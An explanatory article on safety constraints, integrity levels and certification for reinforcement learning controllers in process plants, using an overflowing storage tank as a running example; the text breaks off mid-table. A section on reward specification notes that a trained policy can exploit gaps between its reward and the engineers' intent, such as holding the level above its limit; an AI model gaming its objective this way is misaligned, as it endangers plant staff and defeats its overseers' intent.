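# Safety constraints and certification for reinforcement learning controllers in industrial automation

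## Learned controllers and the protective layers of a plant

Industrial automation uses automatic controllers to run machines and processes. A controller reads sensors and adjusts valves, heaters or motors so that the plant (the machine or process under control) does what its owner wants. An engineer usually writes the rule that turns sensor readings into these adjustments. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, instead produces the rule, called a policy, by trial and error. The policy is usually a neural network, a large formula with many numerical weights that are set by training rather than by hand. A learned controller can save energy and run processes that simpler methods can't handle, but it can also act in ways nobody expected, which is dangerous when the plant contains something like petrol.

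Functional safety aims to prevent that sort of accident. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) defines it as the part of a plant's safety that depends on its protective and control systems working correctly. The field is older than learned controllers, and its methods largely depend on engineers being able to list in advance how equipment can fail.

### Three kinds of controller

A pump fills a storage tank through an inlet valve, customers draw the liquid off through an outlet, and the tank must not overflow. A sensor measures the level. The controller compares the reading with the set point, which is the level the operators want, and opens or closes the inlet valve. This changes the flow and therefore the level, which the sensor measures again, completing a feedback loop. A timer that ran the pump for an hour would use no feedback, and it would overfill any tank that started fuller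 than usual.

Most controllers in the chemical industry are proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controllers. Brandner and Lucia (2025), in *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, attribute this to their simplicity and to the fact that most processes run near a steady state, where a linear approximation is good enough. If e is the error, the set point minus the measured level, the controller moves the valve away from its usual position by P·e + I·∫e dt + D·de/dt. The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. P, I and D are gains that somebody has to tune, and most chemical plants set D to zero. The formula has no term for the brim of the tank, so the level stays below it only if the tuning keeps any overshoot small enough.

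Model predictive control (MPC) can include the tank's brim as an explicit limit. At each step the controller measures the plant, uses a model to predict the effects of different sequences of valve movements, and picks the best sequence that keeps the predicted level within its limits. It applies only the first movement, then measures again and repeats the calculation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that MPC suited chemical plants early on because engineers could write temperature limits directly into the problem and the processes were slow enough for the computers of the time to keep up. *In-Situ Model Validation for Continuous Processes Using In-Network Computing* (2025) notes that control suffers when the model represents the process poorly, and Brandner and Lucia add that a very detailed model can make the calculation too slow to finish in time.

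Reinforcement learning does the optimising beforehand, during training. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) describe its elements in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*. The state is the condition of the plant at a given moment, here the level and the flows in and out. An action is a setting of the inlet valve. After each action the plant moves to a new state and the training program receives a reward, a number that engineers have defined to express what they want. For example, the reward could be a set amount for every litre delivered, with a deduction when the level gets too high. Training searches for the policy with the greatest expected total r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₖ is the reward at step k and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

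An untrained policy acts more or less at random. The training program records which actions led to high total reward and adjusts the network's weights to make those actions more likely. It must also keep trying actions that the current policy would not pick, since one of them may be better. In a demonstration by Schoellig and colleagues, in which a cart has to balance a pole, performance during training is erratic and sometimes gets worse before it improves. Training takes many trials, and on a real tank some of them would spill liquid onto the floor, so engineers often train in a simulator and then move the finished policy to the plant. There the policy no longer needs to explore and only computes a valve position from the sensor readings.

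### What an owner gains

A learned controller offers little for a single tank. *On the Standard Performance Criteria for Applied Control Design* (2025), which compares PID, predictive and learned controllers, recommends learned ones for problems that are hard to model or understand, but not for those a classical controller solves trivially. Learned controllers become more attractive when the tank feeds a distillation column, the column feeds a reactor, and the quality of the raw material varies from week to week. In *When the Plant Thinks Ahead* (2026), the chemical company Evonik gives such fluctuations and the wish to use less energy as reasons for bringing AI into its plants. In *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025) describe a policy for a biological batch process that was trained first on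 an approximate model and then on the true dynamics. It outperformed nonlinear model predictive control because it coped better with uncertainty and model errors.

The technique has also entered commercial products. Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announces AI functions as standard in the company's plant control system, on sale from 19 November 2026. Le Fil IA's *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026) identifies the control function as reinforcement learning and reports that in early 2022 it ran two valves of a distillation column at a Japanese chemical plant for 35 days. The plant later adopted it permanently and needed 40% less steam to hold the liquid level than under manual control. Because the comparison is with manual control, it doesn't show how much of that saving a well-built predictive controller would also have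 made.

### Why its errors are hard to foresee

Part of the problem is specifying the reward. El Mabsout (2022), in *Survey on safe robot control via learning*, calls encoding desired behaviour as a reward a challenging task with its own field of study. Training maximises the reward as written, so a policy can exploit any gap between that reward and what the engineers meant. Brandner and Lucia observe that in practice limits mostly enter the reward as penalties. If the penalty for a minute above the level limit is smaller than the reward for the extra deliveries, the policy that maximises total reward spends its time above the limit. Training under explicit constraints is one response, though someone still has to choose the right constraints.

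A neural network returns a valve position for any set of readings, including those from states it never visited in training, and a plain policy gives no warning when it is extrapolating. An engineer who knows how a PID loop responds to a small error can work out how it will respond to a larger one. A network's responses can't be predicted this way, so good behaviour at a hundred tested states is only limited evidence about the states between them. El Mabsout adds that training runs with the same reward can produce quite different behaviour when only the random seed changes. A test of one policy is therefore weak evidence about a retrained version.

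The simulator adds errors of its own, because its model of the tank never exactly matches the real one. Brandner and Lucia point out that detailed models of chemical processes are often too slow to generate the data that training needs, which pushes engineers towards simpler ones. A common remedy is to vary the simulator's parameters at random during training, so that the policy has to work across a range of tanks. Schoellig and colleagues accept that this compensates for part of the mismatch, but note that it reduces performance by an amount that is difficult to characterise in advance. Their overview of methods lists "none intrinsic" under safety and stability guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning.

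### The layers

Sensible designers allow for failures of normal control, whether a person wrote the policy or an algorithm learned it. They arrange protection in layers, each of which should catch what the previous one missed. *Modern measures of risk reduction in industrial processes* counts the installation itself as the first layer, since a tank with strong walls and spare capacity needs less supervision.

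The next layer is normal control, where a learned controller usually sits. Yokogawa's function, for example, runs in the same field controllers as the ordinary loops. According to HSE, designers of this layer normally aim for flexible operation and maximum production more than accident prevention. HSE's guidance document *Control systems* therefore tells assessors to treat a failure of normal control as the start of an accident and to give normal control no credit as protection. It also calls direct control by a learning system "novel" and asks for an adequate assessment of the risks. HSE wrote the document when parts of the main international standard were still drafts. The word "novel" now seems dated, since Yokogawa lists such a function in its catalogue, but the request for a risk assessment is still relevant.

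If the level keeps rising, an alarm should alert an operator, who can shut the inlet by hand. HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system, the operator fails to take the right action one time in ten. With exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training, that rate might fall to one in a hundred.

The safety instrumented system is the layer behind the operator. It consists of sensors, logic and valves, separate from normal control, that carry out safety functions. A safety function brings the plant to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazard arises. On the tank, a second level sensor would trip a second valve and cut off the flow, whatever the learned controller commands. The system may also include interlocks, which block a dangerous command before it takes effect.

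The last layers are physical. ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems* lists relief valves and rupture discs, which open under excess pressure, and dikes, which hold whatever has escaped. A dike around a tank keeps spilled liquid out of a nearby river, though it doesn't prevent the tank from overflowing.

These layers work only to the extent that they fail independently. The standard example of layers failing together is the Buncefield depot in England, where a petrol tank overflowed in 2005 and the vapour exploded. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the float of the level gauge stuck repeatedly, so staff had taken to timing the filling with alarm clocks, which is the loop without feedback described above. The level alarms took their signal from the same gauge, so a stuck float effectively disabled them too, and a learned controller reading that gauge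 would also have kept the petrol flowing. The remaining safeguard was a separate high-level switch, which was in the wrong position. The Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) concludes that a device alone is not a protection system, because the response to its signal matters as much as the signal.

### Safe states, demands and integrity levels

A safe state is a condition of the plant in which the hazard cannot develop. For machinery, Pilz, a maker of safety equipment, equates it with having the power off, so that all hazardous movement stops. For the tank, it means a closed inlet and a stopped pump. Cutting the power does not make some chemical reactions safe, because they give off heat and would run away without powered cooling and stirring. These reactions need continued action to reach a safe state, and HSE counts the electricity and cooling water needed for that action as part of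 the protective system.

A demand is an event in which normal control fails to keep the plant safe and a safety function has to act. *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) classifies safety functions by how often demands occur, following IEC 61511, the international standard for the process industries. Low-demand functions face at most one demand a year and high-demand functions more than one. A continuous function keeps the plant safe as part of normal operation, so its failure can directly cause the hazard. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) gives the household smoke alarm as an example of a low-demand function, since it is always sensing but may never have to sound.

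The more risk a safety function has to remove, the more reliable it must be. The standards define four levels of reliability, called safety integrity levels (SILs), and SIL 4 is the strictest.

| SIL | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | Continuous (and usually high demand): dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
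| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A low-demand SIL 2 function thus fails on between one in a thousand and one in a hundred demands. In the right-hand column, 10⁻⁵ per hour is one dangerous failure in about eleven years. HSE uses the same figure as the limit for ordinary control. If an owner claims a lower failure rate for a controller to show that the risk is tolerable, the controller counts as a safety-related system and the owner must meet all the obligations that follow.

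The frequency of accidents is roughly the demand rate multiplied by the probability that each protective layer fails. A learned controller can therefore affect safety even when it has no safety function, because it can change the demand rate. Lundteigen and colleagues work through a vessel that collects waste gas, where an instrumented function opens a valve at high pressure and a mechanical element opens at a slightly higher pressure. They set the tolerable frequency at one accident in ten thousand years, and their figures imply that the mechanical element fails one time in a hundred. With two demands a year, the instrumented function can be allowed to fail on at most 5 in 1,000 demands, which is SIL 2. With twenty, the limit is 5 in 10,000, which is SIL 3. A policy that saves money by running closer to the limit, and so trips the protection more often, could leave a plant with a safety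 function one SIL too low, even though the function itself had not changed.

Reliability also depends on testing, because a seized valve looks the same as a working one until it has to move. For a simple chain of sensor, logic and valve, the probability of failure on demand is about half the product of the hidden dangerous failure rate and the time between tests. With the whitepaper's illustrative failure rates, a system that faces two demands a year needs a test about every hundred days. One that faces twenty needs a test every ten days, which the authors regard as unrealistic.

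### What certification covers

Certification is a formal statement, by a body independent of the manufacturer, that something it has examined conforms to a standard. Commercial testing and inspection companies such as Intertek do most of the certification in functional safety. They often certify a component, such as a pressure sensor or a logic unit, and the certificate applies to the uses they examined. Intertek warns clients that certifying a product for one demand mode may limit where they can use it.

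HSE accepts the SIL on a component's certificate as useful evidence if it comes with the test interval and fault tolerance on which it is based, but the owner must still confirm that the complete function, from sensor to valve, reaches the required level. Under IEC 61511, that judgement comes from a functional safety assessment of the installed system. A certificate for the tank's shut-off valve therefore provides no information about the policy that controls the inlet. A manufacturer's sale of learned control as a standard function does not certify it either.

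### How plants change

Tests, assessments and training all reflect the plant as it was at the time, but plants change. A change in how a plant responds to actions is called changing dynamics, or nonstationarity in research papers. Pumps wear and deliver less at the same speed. Deposits narrow a pipe, which engineers call fouling, and the tank drains more slowly. A sticking valve doesn't move under small commands and then jumps. Bloor and colleagues mention catalysts that lose activity, which makes the real process diverge from its model. Other changes are sudden, such as when maintenance staff fit a larger pump or the purchasing department finds a cheaper feedstock.

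A new liquid can even make the level reading wrong. Some gauges calculate the level from the pressure at the bottom of the tank, and HSE warns that their readings shift with density. If the new liquid is 10% less dense, a full tank reads 90%, and a policy trained on the old liquid would keep filling it.

Some changes do not show up in the usual readings. HSE gives the example of a stirrer that loses its blades inside a reactor. The shaft keeps turning at the same speed while the mixture cools less and less effectively, and only a torque measurement would reveal that the blades are gone.

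## Deriving the constraints and training a policy under them

A safety constraint for training consists of a quantity the training program can compute and a limit on that quantity. Both come from a hazard analysis, in which engineers and operators go through the plant part by part and ask what could move each level, flow, pressure or temperature out of its intended range, and what would result. The level in the storage tank could rise until the tank overflows because the inlet valve sticks open, the gauge reads low, customers stop drawing liquid, or the policy keeps filling. The owner then decides how often an overflow would be tolerable, in this example 0.0005 times a year, or once in 2,000 years.

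The policy can't close a stuck valve or get a correct reading from a faulty gauge, so the safety instrumented system has to cover those causes. The policy's constraint covers customers stopping their draw, when the policy can close the valve, and overfilling, which it can learn to avoid.

### From the brim to an inequality

The safety requirement is that no liquid goes over the brim. A cost that arises only when liquid reaches the floor is a poor training signal, because it stays at zero while the level rises. Engineers therefore set a stricter operating limit, within which normal control must keep the plant. The enforcement threshold is lower still, at the point where a protective mechanism must act to keep the plant within the operating limit.

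| Quantity | Value for the tank |
|---|---|
| Cross-section | 1 m² |
| Greatest inflow | 0.02 m³/s |
| Smallest outflow (worst case) | zero |
| Fastest rise | 2 cm/s |
| Overflow | 2.00 m |
| Independent trip | 1.95 m, with its own valve that closes in 2 s |
| Operating limit | 1.90 m |
| Enforcement threshold | below 1.90 m |

The level limits are derived by working down from the brim. While the trip valve closes, the level rises by at most 2 cm/s × 2 s = 4 cm, so a trip at 1.95 m stops it at 1.99 m. The last centimetre has to cover sensor error and delay, and at full inflow the level rises that far in half a second. A pump that delivered a quarter more would use up this margin. The operating limit is 5 cm below the trip so that a small overshoot doesn't shut the tank down. The enforcement threshold depends on how fast the protective mechanism can stop the ordinary inlet flow, and is calculated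 in the section on shields and safety filters.

Schoellig and colleagues write constraints in the general form g(x, u) ≤ 0, where x is the state and u is the action. The tank's constraint is h − 1.90 ≤ 0, where h is the level in metres. A computer can check this inequality at every step.

### What the policy does to the trip

A demand on the trip occurs whenever normal control lets the level reach 1.95 m. If the owner takes no credit for any other layer, the trip's probability of failure on demand may be at most the tolerable overflow frequency divided by the demand rate. With 0.1 demands a year, this limit is 0.0005 / 0.1 = 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band. If a learned controller keeps the tank fuller to deliver more, and demands rise to one a year, the limit falls to 0.0005 / 1 = 0.0005, which is in the SIL 3 band.

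More frequent testing only partly solves the problem. A simple trip that reaches 0.005 with a yearly test would need a test every five weeks to reach 0.0005, and more testing doesn't satisfy the stricter design rules that a SIL 3 function also has to meet.

The original figure of 0.1 per year is already ambitious. One failure of control in ten years is close to the best rate that HSE lets an owner claim for an ordinary controller. At one control step per second, it means one trip in about 300 million steps. Researchers report far higher violation rates for trained policies.

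### Four ways to state a limit

The inequality doesn't specify how strictly the policy must satisfy it. Let the cost cₜ be 1 if the level is above 1.90 m at step t and 0 otherwise. The sum of cₜ over a run is then the number of steps above the limit.

| Form | Formula | Meaning for the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Hard constraint | cₜ = 0 at every step t | The level never exceeds 1.90 m |
| Chance constraint | P(Σ cₜ ≥ C) ≤ δ | With C = 1 and δ = 0.001, at most one run in a thousand exceeds it |
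| Tail risk (conditional value at risk) | average of Σ cₜ over the worst fraction α of runs ≤ d | With α = 0.05, the worst twentieth of runs spend at most d steps above it on average |
| Expected-cost budget | E[Σ γᵗcₜ] ≤ d | All runs together spend at most d steps above it on average, with later steps counting for less |

Most research on constrained training uses the expected-cost budget, which states the safety requirement directly. Its formal setting is the constrained Markov decision process, which adds one or more cost functions, each with a budget, to the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed this framework as the standard way to specify safety. They argue against penalties in the reward because no formula converts a desired level of safety into the right penalty,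 and too large a penalty may prevent the policy from learning anything.

They also consider the objection that constraints only move the problem, because an engineer can specify a cost function as badly as a reward. They reply that prohibitions probably transfer between tasks better than goals do. That seems right for the tank, where the brim stays at 2.00 m whatever the customers order, but it doesn't help if the engineer has left a hazard out of the analysis.

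However, an expected-cost budget gives only statistical guarantees and doesn't prohibit individual violations, as Bloor and colleagues point out using the example of a process with a maximum temperature. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object that such a budget treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones. Discounting also weakens the constraint on later violations. With γ = 0.99, a violation 500 steps into a run counts less than a hundredth as much as one at the start.

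### How a run can overflow within budget

Researchers often compare methods on simulated robots that must reach a goal, push a box or run without touching hazards or breaking a speed limit. The usual limit is 25 cost units per episode, and an episode usually lasts 1,000 steps. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), the most common collection of these tasks, evaluates algorithms against that limit, and *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it.

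Suppose a policy runs the tank for 20 episodes. In 19 of them the level never passes the 1.90 m limit, and in the other it spends 500 steps above it. The average is 500 / 20 = 25 steps per episode, so the policy meets the budget. But it fails a chance constraint that allows violations in 1% of episodes, because 5% of its episodes have one. The worst tenth of its episodes average 250 steps above the limit.

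The budget looks even worse given how fast the tank fills. At full inflow, the level rises from 1.90 m to the brim in only five one-second steps. If the trip failed, a policy could overflow the tank in every episode and still be 20 cost units under budget.

Measured results show the same gap between averages and individual runs. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) reports both the average cost and the share of episodes without any violation. On a task where a robot drives to a goal among hazards, one standard method had an average cost of 17, well within the limit of 25. Yet 21% of its episodes contained violations, and those episodes had an average cost of about 80 (17 divided by 0.21). In the same paper, raising the budget from zero to 15 for a swimming robot with a speed limit reduced the share of violation-free episodes under constrained policy optimization, another standard method,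 from 99% to 0.1%. The trained policy used some of the allowance in almost every episode.

An expected-cost budget suits quantities whose total matters, such as wear, energy or hours outside a comfortable temperature. For the tank, an engineer should set the budget to zero or use a stricter form of constraint, though a zero budget causes problems in training.

### Training with a price on violations

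The Lagrangian method turns the constrained problem into an ordinary one by putting a price on cost. If J_r(π) is the expected total reward of policy π, J_c(π) its expected total cost and d the budget, training seeks to maximise

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ·(J_c(π) − d)

The multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost, and the program adjusts it during training. It runs the current policy in the simulator and records rewards and costs. It then changes the network's weights in the direction that raises L at the current price. Finally it updates the price:

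λ ← clip(λ + η·(Ĵ_c − d), 0, λ_max)

Here Ĵ_c is the estimated cost, η is a small step size, and "clip" keeps the result between zero and a ceiling. With d = 2 and η = 0.1, an estimated cost of 12 raises the Lagrange multiplier by 1. If the estimated cost then falls to 1, the multiplier drops by 0.1 and the policy has slightly more freedom. Training repeats this cycle many times.

The Lagrange multiplier settles where the cost is near the budget d. *Safe Greenhouse Climate Control Using Lagrangian-Constrained PPO with Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) presents this as an advantage for long-term greenhouse regulation, which is reasonable because plants can survive some hours outside the ideal climate. But a generous budget makes a policy less safe, because the method doesn't reward it for staying well below d.

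Because the Lagrange multiplier responds to accumulated excess cost, it can overshoot like the integral term of a PID controller. The policy then becomes too cautious, the multiplier falls, and violations return. *Safety-Gymnasium* reports more of this oscillation for a Lagrangian method than for constrained policy optimization. Adding proportional and derivative terms to the multiplier update can dampen it. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a different technique from control engineering, which estimates disturbances and compensates for them. On four robot tasks, violation rates during training ranged from 47% to 90% with the classical update and from 21% to 50% with the new one. Violations this frequent are harmless in a simulator, but they rule out training this way on a plant that contains petrol.

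With a budget of zero, the multiplier λ can never decrease, because the cost, and therefore Ĵ_c − 0, is never negative. In *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026) simulated a house in Brussels with a heat pump that had to keep the temperature within set bounds while using little electricity. They trained two Lagrangian learners five times each with a zero budget, and λ ended at its ceiling of 100 in all ten runs.

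The finished policies still violated the bounds, by an average of 7.49 and 12.65 kelvin-hours over two-week tests (one kelvin-hour is one degree outside the bounds for one hour), compared with 4.34 for model predictive control. Some violation was unavoidable, because a test could start outside the bounds and the house had no cooling. But ordinary learners with a fixed penalty of 100 averaged only 3.80 and 5.17, while using somewhat more energy. With a zero budget, the Lagrangian method was in effect an indirect way of choosing a large penalty.

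The tank is easier in one respect, because closing the inlet always stops the level from rising. Engineers can therefore choose starting states from which some policy avoids violations, and they should confirm that such a policy exists before training. Otherwise, if the penalty weight stays at its upper limit, they can't tell whether the policy is bad or the task is impossible.

### Constrained policy optimization

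Constrained policy optimization (CPO) calculates each change to the policy under the constraint, without a slowly moving price. As *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* (2026) sets it out, the new policy is the one that maximises

E[A(s, a)]

subject to

J_c(πₖ) + E[A_c(s, a)] / (1 − γ) ≤ d and D_KL(π‖πₖ) ≤ δ

The advantage A(s, a) measures how much more reward action a brings in state s than the current policy πₖ collects from that state on average, and A_c does the same for cost. The first condition therefore requires the current policy's cost plus the estimated change to stay within budget. The second limits how much the new policy can differ from the old one, using a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions.

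The limit on the change is necessary because the program has data only from the current policy. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that these data cannot give the true cost of a different policy, so CPO relies on an estimate that is accurate only for policies close to the current one. In practice, the program replaces the curved functions with simpler local approximations, solves for a step, and shortens the step if a check on the recorded data fails. The theory bounds how large a violation one update can cause but does not rule violations out.

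When no nearby policy meets the budget, CPO switches to a recovery step that reduces cost and ignores reward. Wagner and colleagues found that under a zero budget, CPO can spend much of its training on these recovery steps and end with a policy that is fairly safe but useless. In a task of driving to a goal, 86% of CPO's episodes were free of violations, but its average reward was negative. The equivalent for the tank is a policy that keeps the inlet shut, which prevents overfilling but soon leaves customers with nothing to draw.

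Wagner and colleagues' method requires each update to achieve only a fixed fraction of the possible cost reduction, 75% in the main tests, and uses the remaining freedom to increase reward. They prove that an idealised version reaches zero cost in finite problems where zero cost is possible. The practical version earned positive reward on the driving task, but with violations in 32% of episodes. No method came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, and they recommend adding safeguards when the policy is in use.

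It isn't clear that CPO beats the simpler Lagrangian approach. Ray and colleagues were surprised by how poorly CPO compared. In *Safety-Gymnasium*, CPO exceeded the budget of 25 by 75% on one car task, while a Lagrangian counterpart exceeded it by 8%. CPO did better on some other tasks. An engineer would have to try both on a model of the actual plant.

### Building the constraint into the network

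A third approach restricts what the network can compute. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) sets aside a buffer just inside the limit and forces the policy to be affine there, so its output is a constant plus a weighted sum of the readings. Training must find weights that push the state away from the limit everywhere in the buffer. An affine function over a region with flat sides takes its extreme values at the corners, so checking the buffer's corners, with an allowance for curvature in the plant's behaviour, covers every state in the buffer. This avoids the usual problem that testing a neural network reveals little about untested states.

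For the tank, the buffer could run from 1.80 to 1.90 m. The policy would have to prevent the level from rising within that range. When nobody is drawing liquid, it must therefore keep the inlet shut at 1.80 m and above, and the owner loses the use of 10 cm of the tank's height.

The proof assumes a deterministic plant, an affine constraint, and converged training. It also assumes that the action directly affects the rate of change of the constrained quantity. The tank meets this last condition if the policy sets the inflow directly, because inflow determines how fast the level rises. If the policy instead sends a command to a valve that takes two seconds to move, the level can keep rising after the command to close, and the theorem no longer applies. Customers who open and close the outlet at will also make it harder to treat the plant as deterministic. Bouvier and colleagues tested the method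 on a simulated pendulum and robot arm, where it outperformed the methods they compared it with.

### Violation rates on recent tasks

Process-control results are scarcer than robot results, but some come close to the running example. In *Safe Exploration for Nonlinear Processes Using Online Gaussian Process Learning* (2026), a program explored the behaviour of three connected water tanks whose levels had to stay between 45% and 87%. One level fell to 44.8% without a protective layer, but there were no violations in about 2,000 seconds (33 minutes) when a layer corrected unsafe actions. This is encouraging, but the test was too short to show whether a controller could meet the running example's target of one trip in ten years.

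*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) includes a blending task with limits on inventory and a rule about flows into and out of the tanks. CPO and a Lagrangian method quickly eliminated the inventory violations, but violations of the flow rule increased and settled at a substantial level. A plant with several constraints therefore needs a separate violation count for each, because success on the inventory limits can hide a failure on another constraint.

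Policies can also get worse late in training. *Learning When to Act* (2026) trained Lagrangian policies for three simulated machines with a budget of 0.01. For a pendulum, the best version saved during training had a violation rate of 8% and the final version 43%, though results varied greatly between training runs. For a small quadcopter, the rates were 35% and 59%. A competing method that overrode the action whenever it predicted a violation had no violations, by construction. Owners should therefore test the exact weights they intend to install.

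*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) reports some of the better recent figures, with violations in fewer than 0.5% of episodes on two robot tasks and rewards close to the best of the competing methods. If an episode were a day at the tank and every violation tripped the pump, a rate of 0.5% would mean almost two demands a year on the SIL 2 trip, which was adequate for 0.1 a year. Constrained training clearly reduces violations, but none of these results supports a claim of one failure in ten years.

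### A robot arm with a SIL

In *Safety-Driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Cobots*, Abbas, Mehak and colleagues (2024) trained a robot arm to pick up a cube, with and without an obstacle in the way, and assigned a safety integrity level (SIL) to the result. They took a reduced-speed limit of 250 mm/s from ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, and subtracted a penalty from the reward when the arm exceeded it during a collision. Other penalties covered joint speed and the collisions themselves. These are fixed penalties of the kind that Ray and colleagues criticise, so training did not require the arm to stay within the ISO limit.

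The simulated results were mostly good, with the speed during collisions falling by almost half in the tests without an obstacle. On the real arm, with 20 tests of each task, the safety-trained policy succeeded more often than the plain one. But its joint-speed violations rose from 0.2 to about 1 per test without the obstacle and from 0.3 to 2 with it. Abbas and colleagues suspect that the simulator's physics software caused the increase.

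They then estimated integrity under IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety. They divided the number of control steps by the number of violations and called the result the mean time to failure. On the real arm, this was 440 steps for the plain policy and 742 for the safety-trained one. Their reported probabilities of failure on demand, 0.0023 and 0.0013, are the reciprocals of these numbers. Both fall in the SIL 2 band, and a safety expert agreed with the rating.

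A probability of failure on demand is the number of times a safety function failed divided by the number of times it had to act. This calculation divides by the number of control steps instead, so it doesn't measure what a SIL measures. If the computer issued commands ten times as often and the arm moved exactly as before, the same formula would give a failure probability ten times lower and the policy would reach SIL 3. At one step per second, 742 steps between violations is about 12 minutes, whereas even SIL 1 in continuous operation allows only one dangerous failure in about eleven years.

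The plain policy, which had no safety training, also received SIL 2, so the grade is no evidence that the training worked. Abbas and colleagues judged the failures in their set-up to be non-hazardous, so a violation in their count is not the same as a dangerous failure. That counts in their favour, but it makes the figures even less suitable for estimating how often a dangerous failure would occur.

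Training under constraints is therefore not evidence of a safety function's integrity, but it can help justify an assumed demand rate, provided the owner measures that rate on the plant. For the tank, this means recording how often and by how much the level passes 1.90 m, and how often it reaches 1.95 m. At 0.1 demands a year, the owner would expect only one demand in ten years, so a new learned controller can't demonstrate that rate by operation alone. Until the owner has better evidence, it is safer to design the trip for one demand a year and accept the cost of SIL 3.

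## Deciding what the learned controller may control

If an owner can't yet show how often a policy will trip the protection, they can still limit the harm from its mistakes by limiting what it controls. Yokogawa (2022) distinguishes three uses of AI in plant control: suggesting set points to operators, entering set points in place of operators, and moving valves directly. A fourth level of authority, possible in principle, is for the policy to perform the safety function itself. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI in functional safety, grades uses of AI in its own way, but these four levels are enough to compare the options for the tank.

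| Authority | What the policy decides on the tank | What can still stop a bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | A suggested set point or valve position | The operator, then the trip |
| Set points | The level the PID loop aims for | Fixed bounds, the PID loop, the operator, the trip |
| Direct control | The position of the inlet valve | Limits on valve commands, the operator, the trip |
| Safety function | When to close the trip valve | Nothing before the liquid reaches the dike |

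### Advising an operator

Advice is the easiest use to introduce, because the existing controls stay in place and the operator can ignore a bad suggestion. It also makes evidence easy to collect, since engineers can log each suggestion next to what the operator did and investigate the disagreements. But advice only works for decisions slow enough for a person to review. An operator can consider a new set point every 15 minutes, whereas the tank's level can rise from the operating limit to the brim in five seconds.

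People may also stop checking advice that is nearly always right. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight other agencies, from the US and six allied countries, warn of this in *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). Operational technology means the computers and devices that run physical equipment. The agencies say operators who rely on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skill of running the equipment by hand. They recommend training staff to check AI outputs against other sensors and their own senses.

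HSE's assumption that an operator fails one time in ten applies to someone responding to an alarm. A bad suggestion arrives without an alarm, so an owner shouldn't assume that operators will catch nine out of ten. Engineers could get a better estimate from a trial, by inserting some deliberately bad suggestions and counting how many the operators accept.

### Choosing set points within bounds

Many plants already use advanced process control, in which software uses a mathematical model of the process to calculate set points and passes them to the PID loops. A learned controller can replace the model while the PID loops continue to move the valves.

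For the tank, a few lines of ordinary code outside the network could accept only set points between 1.20 and 1.70 m and change the set point by no more than 1 cm a minute. The PID loop would then receive a reasonable target whatever the network produced. If the policy stopped working, the loop could hold the last accepted value or return to a default.

These bounds apply to the set point, not the level itself, so a badly tuned loop can still overshoot, and a loop that reads a faulty gauge will overfill the tank. In a plant with many loops, set points that are each within their bounds may form a dangerous combination, such as a high feed rate with little cooling.

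The main advantage is that engineers can test the arrangement without understanding the network. They move the set point to each bound at the fastest permitted rate, under the worst disturbances they expect, and measure the overshoot. If the level never exceeds the set point by more than 15 cm, an upper bound of 1.70 m on the set point keeps the level at or below 1.85 m, safely under the operating limit. With several loops, they have to test combinations of set points, and the number of combinations grows quickly as loops are added.

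### Moving the valves directly

Direct control makes sense where PID loops and advanced process control have failed. They had failed on the distillation column that Yokogawa's learned controller now runs at an ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances with similar boiling points. Operators had to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, which Yokogawa sponsored, ENEOS deliberately left alone the loops that already worked well.

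The companies increased the policy's authority in steps. They trained it on a simulator of the plant, then checked its decisions against past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. For the next six months it only gave advice, and operators typed the valve positions they accepted into the control system. It took over the valves on 17 January 2022. According to Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, the AI moved the valves in ways operators had not thought of during the 35-day trial that followed. This led nervous operators to phone a colleague and ask whether they could stop it, but they left it running.

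Yokogawa has since applied the same algorithm at a much larger site, the Fadhili gas plant of the Saudi oil company Aramco. Yokogawa (2025) describes several coordinated learned controllers that run a unit where amine, a liquid absorbent, removes acid gases from natural gas. The companies introduced the controllers in three phases after training and evaluating them on a simulator.

| | Yokkaichi distillation column | Fadhili acid gas removal |
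|---|---|---|
| Controlled | Two valves | The core process of the unit |
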